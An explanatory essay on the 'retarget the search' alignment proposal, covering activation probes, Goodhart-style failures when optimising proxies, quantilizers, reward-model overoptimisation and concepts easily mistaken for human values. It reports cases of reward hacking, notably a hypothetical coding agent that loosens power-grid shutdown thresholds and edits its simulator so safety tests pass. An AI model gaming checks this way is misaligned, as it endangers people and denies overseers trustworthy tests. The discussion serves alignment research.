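# Identifying a concept inside an AI system with enough confidence to optimise for it

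## What is retargeting a search, and what does it ask of interpretability?

Retargeting the search is a proposal for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes its goals into it by hand. Under the proposal, researchers would find a trained network's internal concept of what people value (or of what its user intends) and make that concept the goal of the network's planning. Finding this concept is a task for interpretability, the study of how neural networks represent information and compute with it.

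John Wentworth (2022) proposed the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It was still the last step of his plan for alignment in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025). The entry *Natural abstractions* in an online review of AI safety research estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the surrounding research programme. The proposal matters beyond this small group because it requires knowing a concept well enough to optimise for it, which is about the most anyone could ask of interpretability.

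### Reading and changing a network's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. A direction is a fixed list of the same length, which can be pictured as an arrow in the space where activations are points. Many concepts seem to have their own direction, such that the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

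Suppose a researcher wants to find the direction for "tree" in a toy network whose activations have only three numbers. The network's activations average (4, 1, 2) on a set of sentences about trees and (1, 1, 3) on a comparison set without trees. She subtracts the second average from the first to get a candidate tree direction, (3, 0, −1). To score a new sentence, she multiplies its activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The tree sentences average 10 on this score and the others average 0, so 5 is a sensible cut-off. A sentence about an oak with activation (5, 2, 1) scores 14, which is above the cut-off. The direction and the cut-off together make a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from activations.

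She can also intervene by steering or ablation. Steering means adding the direction to an activation and watching how behaviour changes. A sentence about a car with activation (2, 2, 3) scores 3. Adding the direction changes the activation to (5, 2, 2), which scores 13, and if the direction represents trees, the network's next words should shift toward trees. Ablation means removing the direction from an activation. The oak activation contains 1.4 times the direction, and subtracting that much leaves (0.8, 2, 2.4), which scores zero. If the network can then no longer answer questions about the oak, something in it depended on the direction. But if all her tree sentences happened to be set outdoors, the direction is partly about the outdoors, and she could not tell from this arithmetic.

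Dictionary learning breaks activations into sums of a few directions from a large learned list, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Researchers usually do this with a small network called a sparse autoencoder.

Surgery of this sort can already redirect a real model on a small scale. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome, and looked for the place where the model represents the next job before it writes any code for it. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. When they copied those outputs into a run in a different programming language, the model carried out the copied job there in 96 per cent of cases at best. (Another language model judged success and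 gave credit for partial implementations.)

In the ablations, the model could still do the next job when the researchers hid the job's description from about 93 per cent of the upper-layer heads and left it visible to the 122. But hiding it from the 122 alone also did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when they hid it from a wider set of 250. So the 122 heads carry the job, but other parts of the model can apparently carry it without them. The prompt spelled out the job, which lasted for a few lines of code.

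### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth first assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. This hypothesis says that a wide variety of minds, trained or evolved in the same environment, arrive at roughly the same concepts because the environment favours them. *The Plan − 2025 Update* works through his usual example, a gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help to predict anything. A human and a superintelligence would both end up with those quantities. If something similar holds for human values, for what a user intends, or for corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it), then a capable AI will have a concept of it for researchers to find.

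Values are very different from gases. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may come less naturally to an AI.

The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system, a process that accepts any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it, much as a route planner accepts any destination. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, because search takes far more computation than specialised rules of thumb. *Searching for Goals*, which tested a small agent in a toy world, found partly redirectable reflexes but no redirectable long-range planning. Wentworth answers that a general search can generate rules of thumb for each new goal. If he is right, the remaining difficulty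 is identifying the concept.

With both assumptions in place the procedure is short:

1. Identify the AI's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Identify the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it plans for that concept.

This kind of search also calls itself on smaller problems. For example, a system planning a trip has to plan how to reach the airport. Wentworth therefore adds in the comments that only the outermost call should receive the new goal, and that the calls beneath it should still work on whatever subproblem comes up.

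Alignment researchers usually split their problem into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to adopt that goal rather than another that happened to score well during training. Wentworth claims that retargeting "completely and totally eliminates" the inner problem, because researchers set the goal directly, but leaves the outer problem unchanged. He calls the plan a "true reduction" because, in his view, it removes one hard part of the problem and leaves something simpler, while other schemes only move the hard part from one black box to another.

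This seems fair if researchers have identified the right concept. But if they point the search at a concept that matches "what the user intends" in every case they tried and differs from it elsewhere, the system will have a goal nobody chose. That looks a lot like inner misalignment again, except that people installed the goal. The reduction therefore replaces an unsolved training problem with the problem of finding enough evidence that the concept is the right one.

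Wentworth himself suspects that finding the concept will be more like "writing our intended target in the AI's internal concept-language" than searching through ready-made concepts. If so, there may be no single direction to find, and researchers would have to build the target from parts and combine them correctly. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express than "human values", but leaves the question to experiment. He would also repeat the retargeting throughout training, while the search is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system does not appear before anyone has intervened.

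His larger worry is that the plan is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence. If people aim one at a slightly wrong target, it is "game over". Ideally, the target would include enough corrigibility that people could still fix a near miss. He also wants the AI to be competent enough that its target survives a change in its picture of the world. These two aims are in tension, since a system weak enough for people to survive their mistakes with it may be too weak to hold a stable concept of what they want.

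### Why a target needs more than a monitor

Much interpretability work aims to monitor a model by reading its internals to learn what it is doing. A monitor can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to read an agent's internal map of a grid, including the agent's location and its goal's. The probes were 75 per cent accurate before the agent had reasoned about its move and 60 per cent afterwards, and the positions they recovered were imprecise. The agent's moves were still broadly consistent with the recovered map. This is useful to know because a move that looks like a mistake on the true grid can be sensible on the agent's own inaccurate map.

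A search target can tolerate less error than a monitor. A monitor scores whatever cases arise, so its errors matter in proportion to how often they occur. A search keeps the highest-scoring of many options, and an option can score high because it is good or because the score overrates it. Errors too rare to matter in a monitor can therefore determine what the search picks. A filter built on the tree direction is useful even if it lets through a few texts about camping trips. A program that generates a million texts and keeps the one with the highest tree score might return a jumble of references to bark, moss and tent pegs. How bad this gets depends on how selective the search is and how the errors are distributed.

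Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, says that approximate measures are fine to optimise, provided they are approximately right everywhere. If a score lies within ε of the true value for every option, the option it ranks highest is within 2ε of the best one available, because the score can overrate the winner by at most ε and underrate the true best by at most ε. He contrasts this with the old story of the Soviet nail factory, which made heaps of tiny useless tacks when planners counted its nails and big useless lumps of metal when they weighed them. Each measure stopped tracking usefulness at all for some options, and optimisation favoured those options.

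So retargeting needs a located concept that is roughly right wherever the search can reach, not just highly accurate on the cases people happened to test. Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* would like to set the value of concepts by hand in systems whose programmers build the search themselves. The commenter notes that edge cases arise both because the AI keeps learning new things and because it may consider innovative plans that would take the world outside anything it has encountered. Even a thorough test set would therefore not cover all the plans the AI might consider.

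Shah compares retargeting with debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose interpretability stays weak, and the debaters can make credible claims only about whether particular neurons are active. One debater could still point out that its opponent's neurons for synthesising pathogens are active, and the judge would learn something. Shah observes that retargeting cannot use interpretability that weak at all. He allows that on some background assumptions the weak version of debate might not reduce the risk of catastrophe either.

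Wentworth replied that these were "the relevant cruxes", and he did not claim that his plan copes well with poor tools. The post offers a partial defence. If natural abstractions fail, interpretability may fail altogether, and many of the rival schemes would then fail too. But interpretability could also be weak because the tools are mediocre, even if the concepts are natural. Such tools would still help debate somewhat, but they wouldn't help retargeting.

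Wentworth says good enough tools would translate between the network's concepts and people's concepts, and the translation would have to be accurate on both sides. On the network's side, researchers have to know which internal structures are its real units of representation. As a baseline, he imagines working with ROME, a technique for editing single facts in a language model. He expects it to fail because the components it edits turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. He thinks this happens when people pick neurons or directions as the units because they are simple to measure.

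On the human side, someone has to specify the concept. One option is ordinary language, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that puts activations into words. But someone then has to check that the words mean to their reader what the structure means in the network, which Wentworth considers a central problem in its own right. He would prefer a mathematical definition, and gives the example of engineers worried about a device leaking secrets by radio. If they require zero correlation between the radio signal and the secret, a clever adversary can still recover the secret from subtler statistical patterns. Requiring zero mutual information instead leaves no pattern to exploit. This standard is hard to meet for other concepts, since nobody has a comparable formula for "what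 the user intends".

Even perfect interpretability tools could find only the concepts a network contains. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. He cares about something real, but "soul" is a poor pointer to it, and as he learns more he could come to care about any of several things. According to the post, networks learn a concept only as finely as their training requires. A search aimed at an imprecise concept might behave well for a while, until the network learns distinctions that the concept didn't previously need to capture. The post suggests building the retargeting into every step of training, which requires a good specification of the target from the start.

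The network may also never have needed the whole concept. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a mouse that learns to search a grid for cheese but knows only that it is looking for something yellow. Its goal depends partly on the grid, so inspecting the mouse alone would miss part of the goal. If someone found the mouse's internal target, labelled it "cheese" and aimed a much stronger search at it in a bigger world, the search could turn up many yellow things that aren't cheese.

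## How accurate must a concept be before a search maximises it?

A concept can have a small average error on ordinary plans and still be unsafe to maximise. Suppose the true values of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two candidate concepts score them. Concept A is slightly wrong about every plan, because its score is the true value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Concept B is right about all but one plan in 10,000, and each of these exceptions is worth −5 but scores 10. B looks much better in testing. Its mean squared error is 0.0225, against 0.25 for A, and its scores correlate with the true values at 0.99, against 0.89 for A.

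If a search draws a million plans and keeps the top scorer, using A gets it a plan worth about 4.4 on average, when the best of the million is worth about 4.9. Using B, it picks one of the roughly 100 exceptions among the million plans and gets −5. B's regret (how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one available) is therefore nearly 10, even though its average error is tiny. If the search had drawn only ten plans, B would have been the better concept, because only about one in a thousand such searches would include an exception.

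Whether a measure stays good when a search maximises it depends a great deal on what its errors look like. People usually discuss such failures under the heading of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too sweeping as a law, because A remained a fairly good measure under the same search.

### Errors that selection can tolerate

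A plan's score V is the sum of its true value U and an error X, so V = U + X. In the mildest case, U and X are independent and both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with mean zero and variances σU² and σX². We want to know the average true value of a plan with score v.

To find out, pick the number b that makes U − bV uncorrelated with V. The covariance of U with V is σU², because the independent error contributes nothing, and the variance of V is σU² + σX². So b has to be σU²/(σU² + σX²). Uncorrelated quantities are independent when they are jointly Gaussian, so the average of U − bV stays at zero whatever the score is. This gives

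E[U | V = v] = v · σU² / (σU² + σX²).

If value and error have equal variances, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and a plan that scores 8 is worth 4. Both scores overstate the plans' value, but the higher-scoring plan is still the better choice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula for what they call regressional Goodhart. They point out that if this were the only kind of error, the true value would always rise with the score.

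Selection strength measures how hard a search selects. A search that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, which is the range of ordinary plans, has a selection strength of log2(1/q) bits, so each extra bit halves the pool. With equal variances, choosing from the top 1 per cent (6.6 bits) gives a plan worth 1.9 standard deviations more than an average plan, and choosing from the top 0.01 per cent (13.3 bits) gives one worth 2.8 standard deviations more than average. Doubling the selection strength thus increases the gain by about half.

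Papers on language models use a closely related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a random choice from the top fraction q, the KL divergence from the base distribution is exactly log2(1/q) bits.

### Errors that cancel the benefit

The formula above depends on the errors being Gaussian. The rarity of a Gaussian deviation, measured in bits, grows roughly with the square of its size, so large deviations are very rare. A high score is therefore most likely to come from a fairly good plan combined with a fairly large error, which means that the plan's true value contributes part of the score.

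Other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 plans, so finding one takes about 10 bits of selection. An error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 plans, which takes only 3 bits more. Because a large error needs so little extra selection to become larger, a very high score is most likely to come from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary plan. If the true value U is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, plans that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.3, and plans that score above 100 average about 0.03.

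*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for cases where error and value are independent and the average value is finite. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value of the selected plan falls back to that of an average plan as the score threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no ceiling, the expected value grows without limit.

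They also show that heavy tails can defeat a common safeguard. Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score responses, and the chat model learns to produce responses that score well. To keep the chat model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, developers usually penalise its KL divergence from the model they started with. But suppose errors follow the 1/x³ pattern and the chat model learns to give a response that scores above 10,000 once in every thousand responses. This raises its average score by about 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.03 bits, because it behaves normally the rest of the time, and the true value of its responses need not have improved. The paper notes that training won't necessarily find this strategy, but the penalty does little to prevent it.

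To check whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly Gaussian. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked Gaussian, but the larger model's were harder to classify. These results are mildly reassuring, although light-tailed scores, such as Gaussian ones, only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search for extreme scores covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

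It also leaves a puzzle, since Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall under heavy optimisation, which light-tailed errors can't cause if they are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors are not independent. They give an example in which the score is exact except for middling plans, with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, so an ordinary check for bias would find nothing wrong. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling plan with a huge error than from a plan really worth 10. At very high scores the search therefore gets plans worth no more than about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because plans at the top of the middling range need the smallest error. The search stops being useful either way.)

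For a located concept, dependent errors seem more likely, because if the concept leaves something out, its errors won't be random noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation with a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal, that counts only some of the attributes people care about. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The system maximises only the first two, which are easier to measure. All four compete for users' limited attention, so the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100.

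Suppose revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and cannot go below zero. At first the system can raise revenue and engagement with little loss of diversity and well-being, and it might reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20. But the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1. In the earlier notation, X is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, so the error grows by exactly the amount that sum falls.

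Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, since otherwise the system could trade away a little more of it. If the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and feasible gains elsewhere can't make up for unlimited losses in them, total value ends below any given level. The model assumes that all the attributes draw on shared resources and that the system optimises one fixed proxy to the end. Under these assumptions, a concept that captures nine tenths of what people value offers no assurance about the remaining tenth. The paper also shows that letting people revise the proxy along the way can avoid the loss.

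### A bound for searches among ordinary plans

One guarantee requires only that serious errors are rare, whatever their shape and whether or not they are independent. Let ε now be the fraction of ordinary plans that are bad but score highly, and suppose a search picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q. Even if all these bad plans are in that top fraction, they make up at most ε/q of it, so the search picks one with probability at most ε/q.

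Take ε = 1 in 10,000, the rate of exceptions in concept B:

| Top fraction q | Selection strength | Maximum risk of a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 10% |
| 0.01% | 13.3 bits | 100% |

At 13.3 bits the bound guarantees nothing. The maximum risk is ε times 2 to the power of the selection strength in bits, so each extra bit doubles it. Picking the best of a million is roughly 20 bits of selection. To keep the maximum risk below 1 per cent at that strength, ε would have to be below about one in 100 million, and establishing that would take correspondingly more testing. The bounds also add up across choices, so an agent that makes 100 choices with a maximum risk of 1 per cent each has a combined bound of 100 per cent.

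Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed agents that choose in this way and called them quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the post announcing her work, illustrates the danger of maximising with an agent that tries to make as much money as it can on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer might instead choose at random among the most profitable 1 per cent of strategies that human traders would come up with. It would then crash the market by accident at most 100 times as often as human traders, who rarely do so.

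The same reasoning limits how severe the harm is. Choosing from the top fraction q multiplies no plan's probability by more than 1/q, so it also multiplies the average unscored harm by at most 1/q. But *When to use quantilization* explains that the original guarantee assumes the part of the value missing from the score is never positive. If careful traders also do some good that the score ignores, selecting for profit could remove it, and the quantilizer could do worse than the people it draws on. The post argues that the base distribution can be trusted because people may forget some possible failures when they write down a goal, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

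Quantilizers give up a lot of optimisation power for this safety. A selection strength of 6.6 bits is roughly what a company gets by having a hundred employees each draft a plan and choosing the best one. That is useful, but much less than people hope to get from a superintelligence.

A different guarantee starts from the correlation between score and true value. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like typical human drivers. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose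 regulation, and in RLHF, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down when the researchers optimised the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved from its base. A simple bound of this kind works as follows. If U and V are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary plans, and their correlation there is r, then U equals rV plus a leftover part that has variance 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with V on those plans. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift with chi-squared divergence D can change the average of the leftover part by at most √((1 − r²)D). The gain in U is therefore at least r times the gain in V, minus √((1 − r²)D).

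For a random choice from the top fraction q, D is 1/q − 1. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and r is 0.99, the guaranteed gain at q = 1 per cent is about 2.6 − 1.4, or 1.2 standard deviations. At q = 0.01 per cent, the same calculation gives 3.9 − 14.1, which is negative, so no gain is guaranteed. With r = 0.9, no gain is guaranteed even at q = 1 per cent. The ε/q bound broke down in the same way, because neither a high correlation nor a low rate of bad plans limits how wrong the score can be in the far tail.

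Chi-squared divergence is a better warning sign here than KL divergence. The chat model with one outlandish response in every thousand has a KL divergence of about 0.03 bits but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes led to higher true reward in every environment, and the chi-squared penalty often did better than the KL version.

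All these guarantees require the search to stay near the base distribution. A search that constructs plans step by step can leave it entirely. Kwa and colleagues did this on a small scale when they edited short strings of tokens to raise a reward model's score. The best string they found had a probability of about 1 in 2^1,900 under the chat model, so sampling would never have found it. It scored only moderately higher than normal responses, which is part of why they think that reward model has light tails. An ε measured on ordinary plans gives no information about outputs this unlikely, because none would appear among the tests. Yet the general-purpose search Wentworth has in mind would be valuable largely for finding plans people would never have thought of.

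### How much optimisation reward models can take

Researchers have measured these limits mainly on reward models. This requires knowing the true value of each response, and asking people to rate every response is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised against the proxies, either by generating n responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest or by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

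The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n was

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at four times the KL divergence of the peak the whole gain has gone. The authors chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 8.5 bits of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 14.4 bits. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger model writing the responses did not overoptimise noticeably more than a smaller one.

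Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between proxy and true value breaks down outside the training data. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then favour absurdly long ones. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

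They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A bit is therefore a well-defined unit for selection among samples, but only a rough measure of how much optimisation a training run has applied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. It used another language model's verdicts in place of the true value.

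The curve did not show how far additional data extends the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measured this with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any amount of selection.

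This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend persisted with noise that flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fits much worse.

Their theory explains the pattern by treating the true values of responses as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Making full use of each additional bit of optimisation therefore requires roughly twice as many comparisons. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested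 this with human judgements or with policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the result agrees with the ε/q bound, where each extra bit requires halving ε.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how much information someone would need to make a target safe for an extremely capable maximiser. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, with the goal of reducing outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't have done this. People can patch any failure they identify, but Marklund et al. argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

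In this model, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true value to be safe, where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is large when the safety threshold is far above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. The bound is divided by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of alternatives.

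The minimum information required depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal gives 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be prohibitive in practice, because specifying even a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Wentworth hopes that a natural concept generalises much more widely, and that a network has already learned the necessary information from its training data. The bound therefore doesn't rule out retargeting. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy improves on the starting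 point if people limit the optimisation enough.

### An agent with no wish to fool itself

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that the problem comes from designs that maximise a grader's output over all possible plans, and that an agent can care about something without working this way. A person who wants a million dollars could plan to convince herself that she already has it, but she has no reason to carry out that plan, because it wouldn't get her the money. Likewise, an agent that cares about something would use its evaluations to get it, without looking for inputs that fool them. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a system is more likely to exploit an evaluator if its training directly rewards it for the evaluator's output, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. By Turner's argument,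 a concept could be less accurate if it shapes which plans the agent thinks of and the agent compares only a handful of them, since that is weak selection among fairly ordinary plans. But this would not help with retargeting if the search simply maximises the located concept's score. Even an agent with no wish to fool itself will tend to choose a plan it overrates if it compares a million of them, and the concept it cares about could still be slightly wrong.

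## Which other concepts could be mistaken for human values?

A network that predicts people well probably contains many concepts that resemble human values. Suppose researchers find a direction on which kind acts score high and cruel acts score low. That pattern fits the intended concept, but it also fits "acts that people praise" and "acts that a polite chatbot would recommend". These rival concepts match the intended one on the evidence so far but differ from it elsewhere. Researchers have to rule them out to identify the intended concept, and more evidence that fits all of the candidates doesn't help.

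### Concepts that usually agree with human values

The concept most easily mistaken for human values is probably what people say they value. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth defines a person's values as roughly the things they yearn for when they imagine them. He contrasts these with "goodness", the messages people spread about what others should value. A loving family scores highly on both, so many everyday examples won't separate them. But a gay man whose parents taught him that homosexuality is wrong may sincerely say he values a life without male partners and still yearn for a male partner. Wentworth notes that such teaching can add shame but usually does little to change the attraction.

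People's approval of what they see could also be mistaken for their values. A homeowner may approve of a new kitchen and never learn that the wiring behind the tiles is dangerous. Paid raters' labels can differ from both approval and values, because raters work quickly and follow written instructions. If the instructions reward answers that cite sources, raters may give a high rating to an answer full of irrelevant citations that none of them would want for themselves.

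A network that learns from text also learns what sounds virtuous. One reviewer of Wentworth's post *Alignment By Default* (2020) imagines an AI that maximises "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term. The reviewer expects such an AI to produce a lot of performative virtue and in-group signalling, with little or no improvement in the world. Chat models may also have a concept of what people expect an AI assistant to endorse. If a novelist asks for help with a murderer's monologue, people may expect the assistant to soften it, but the novelist and her readers want it to be frightening.

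Some concepts that could be mistaken for human values aren't about values. A commenter on the post lists quantities that might rise and fall with human values throughout training: dopamine in people's brains, the curve of their lips, presses of a reward button and perhaps the money in their bank accounts. A strong enough search for one of these could fill the universe with tiny smiley faces.

### Why values are harder to specify than to learn

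*Alignment By Default* asks whether ordinary training might produce an aligned AI. Wentworth begins with a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict everything their values lead them to do, so in some sense it contains those values. But nobody could optimise for them without a rule for reading them off from the molecules, which Wentworth calls the embedding. He argues that any good enough predictor of people contains their values, so the hard part is specifying where in the predictor they are.

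The same is true of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but has no simple variable for "tree". Yet many neural networks have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, although nobody designed one. As with the gas, Wentworth's explanation is that very little of the detail helps to predict anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep only a summary.

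He thinks "human" is a natural summary in the same way, and that people's values are part of the information in that summary, much as branching patterns are part of the information in the summary "tree". He gives about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values.

In later replies to reviewers, Wentworth says he is fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields. He is much less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions, because they vary across cultures far more than the idea of a tree does. Human values could still have a simple embedding if they are a short combination of natural concepts. But other short combinations of the same concepts would also have simple embeddings,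 and "what people praise" is presumably one of them.

Researchers might also fail to recognise the embedding when they saw it. Wentworth says we don't know the "type signature" of human values, a programmers' term for the kinds of input and output a function has. Values could be a number for each state of the world, a ranking of options, a set of rules about actions or a process by which people revise their wishes. The toy tree direction scores a sentence. If values are a process of revision, a direction like that could at best track what the process currently favours.

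### When noisy labels favour the right concept

Training a probe on examples labelled "good" and "bad" selects the concept that best fits the labels. The labels come from people with their own habits and blind spots, so that concept is likely to be "what these people label as good". Wentworth suggests that a learner might still find the intended concept if the labels are too noisy for it to model those habits, because the intended concept is simple and predicts the labels nearly as well. The labels would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them, and Wentworth warns that "this window may not even exist".

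A small calculation shows what the window depends on. Suppose a learner looks for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to specify a concept plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Specifying the intended concept takes 20 bits, enough to pick one concept out of about a million. The raters' habits flip 5 per cent of the labels, and the flips look random to anyone who doesn't know the habits. If the learner uses the intended concept, correcting these flips takes an average of 0.29 bits per label. A rival concept that includes the habits predicts every label, but takes 500 more bits to specify than the intended concept.

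The intended concept gives the shorter description until there are about 1,750 labels (500 divided by 0.29). At the lower end, each noisy label supplies at most 0.71 bits of information, so the learner needs at least 28 labels to pick one concept out of a million. The window therefore runs from a few dozen labels to about 1,750. But if the network already has a concept of what raters label as good, specifying it might take only 5 bits more than the intended concept. The rival then wins after about 18 labels, which is too few to have identified the intended concept, so there is no window. (Real training only loosely resembles this rule, and the numbers are illustrative.)

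Wentworth puts the chance of alignment by this route at 10 to 20 per cent if human values have a simple embedding in the system. He expects most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from human values. If developers try many systems and keep those that seem to behave well, he thinks the most likely failure is a system that only appears to work.

Commenters on the post disagree about how many concepts lie close to human values. One reader asks how we could know that the network hasn't learned many concepts that fit the labels better. Wentworth answers that the space of natural abstractions is "quite discrete", meaning that natural concepts usually have few close neighbours. If so, an approximate pointer may be enough to identify the right one. A reviewer gives the example of a stranger who shares no language with you and points at two power outlets.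 You would guess "power outlet", even though "places not to touch with a screwdriver" fits just as well.

Wentworth says his claim is not obvious and that he isn't ready to write up the full argument. He also concedes that most proxies probably fit some other natural concept better than they fit human values. If the labels record what people on Twitter call ethical, they probably fit some concept of social signalling better.

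A critic replied that a good predictor would have a concept of what people say about values, and probably several, for what different groups say. If the labels depend on what people say, these concepts will fit the labels much better than human values do, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely one of them is to fit best. Wentworth basically agreed, and said his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent came from this problem. The critic's point seems right even if natural concepts are sparse in general, because people talk about values constantly and a network trained on their words will probably learn many concepts in this area.

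Another commenter doubts that even "tree" is so well defined, and predicts that networks trained on different data would often disagree about logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees. The commenter points out that if data points come from a mixture of several bell curves, a large enough sample reveals each curve. But if they come from evenly filled rectangles, two different pairs of rectangles can produce the same L shape, and no amount of data can show which pair produced it. Concepts might be like the rectangles, in which case two networks could fit the same world well and still divide it into different concepts.

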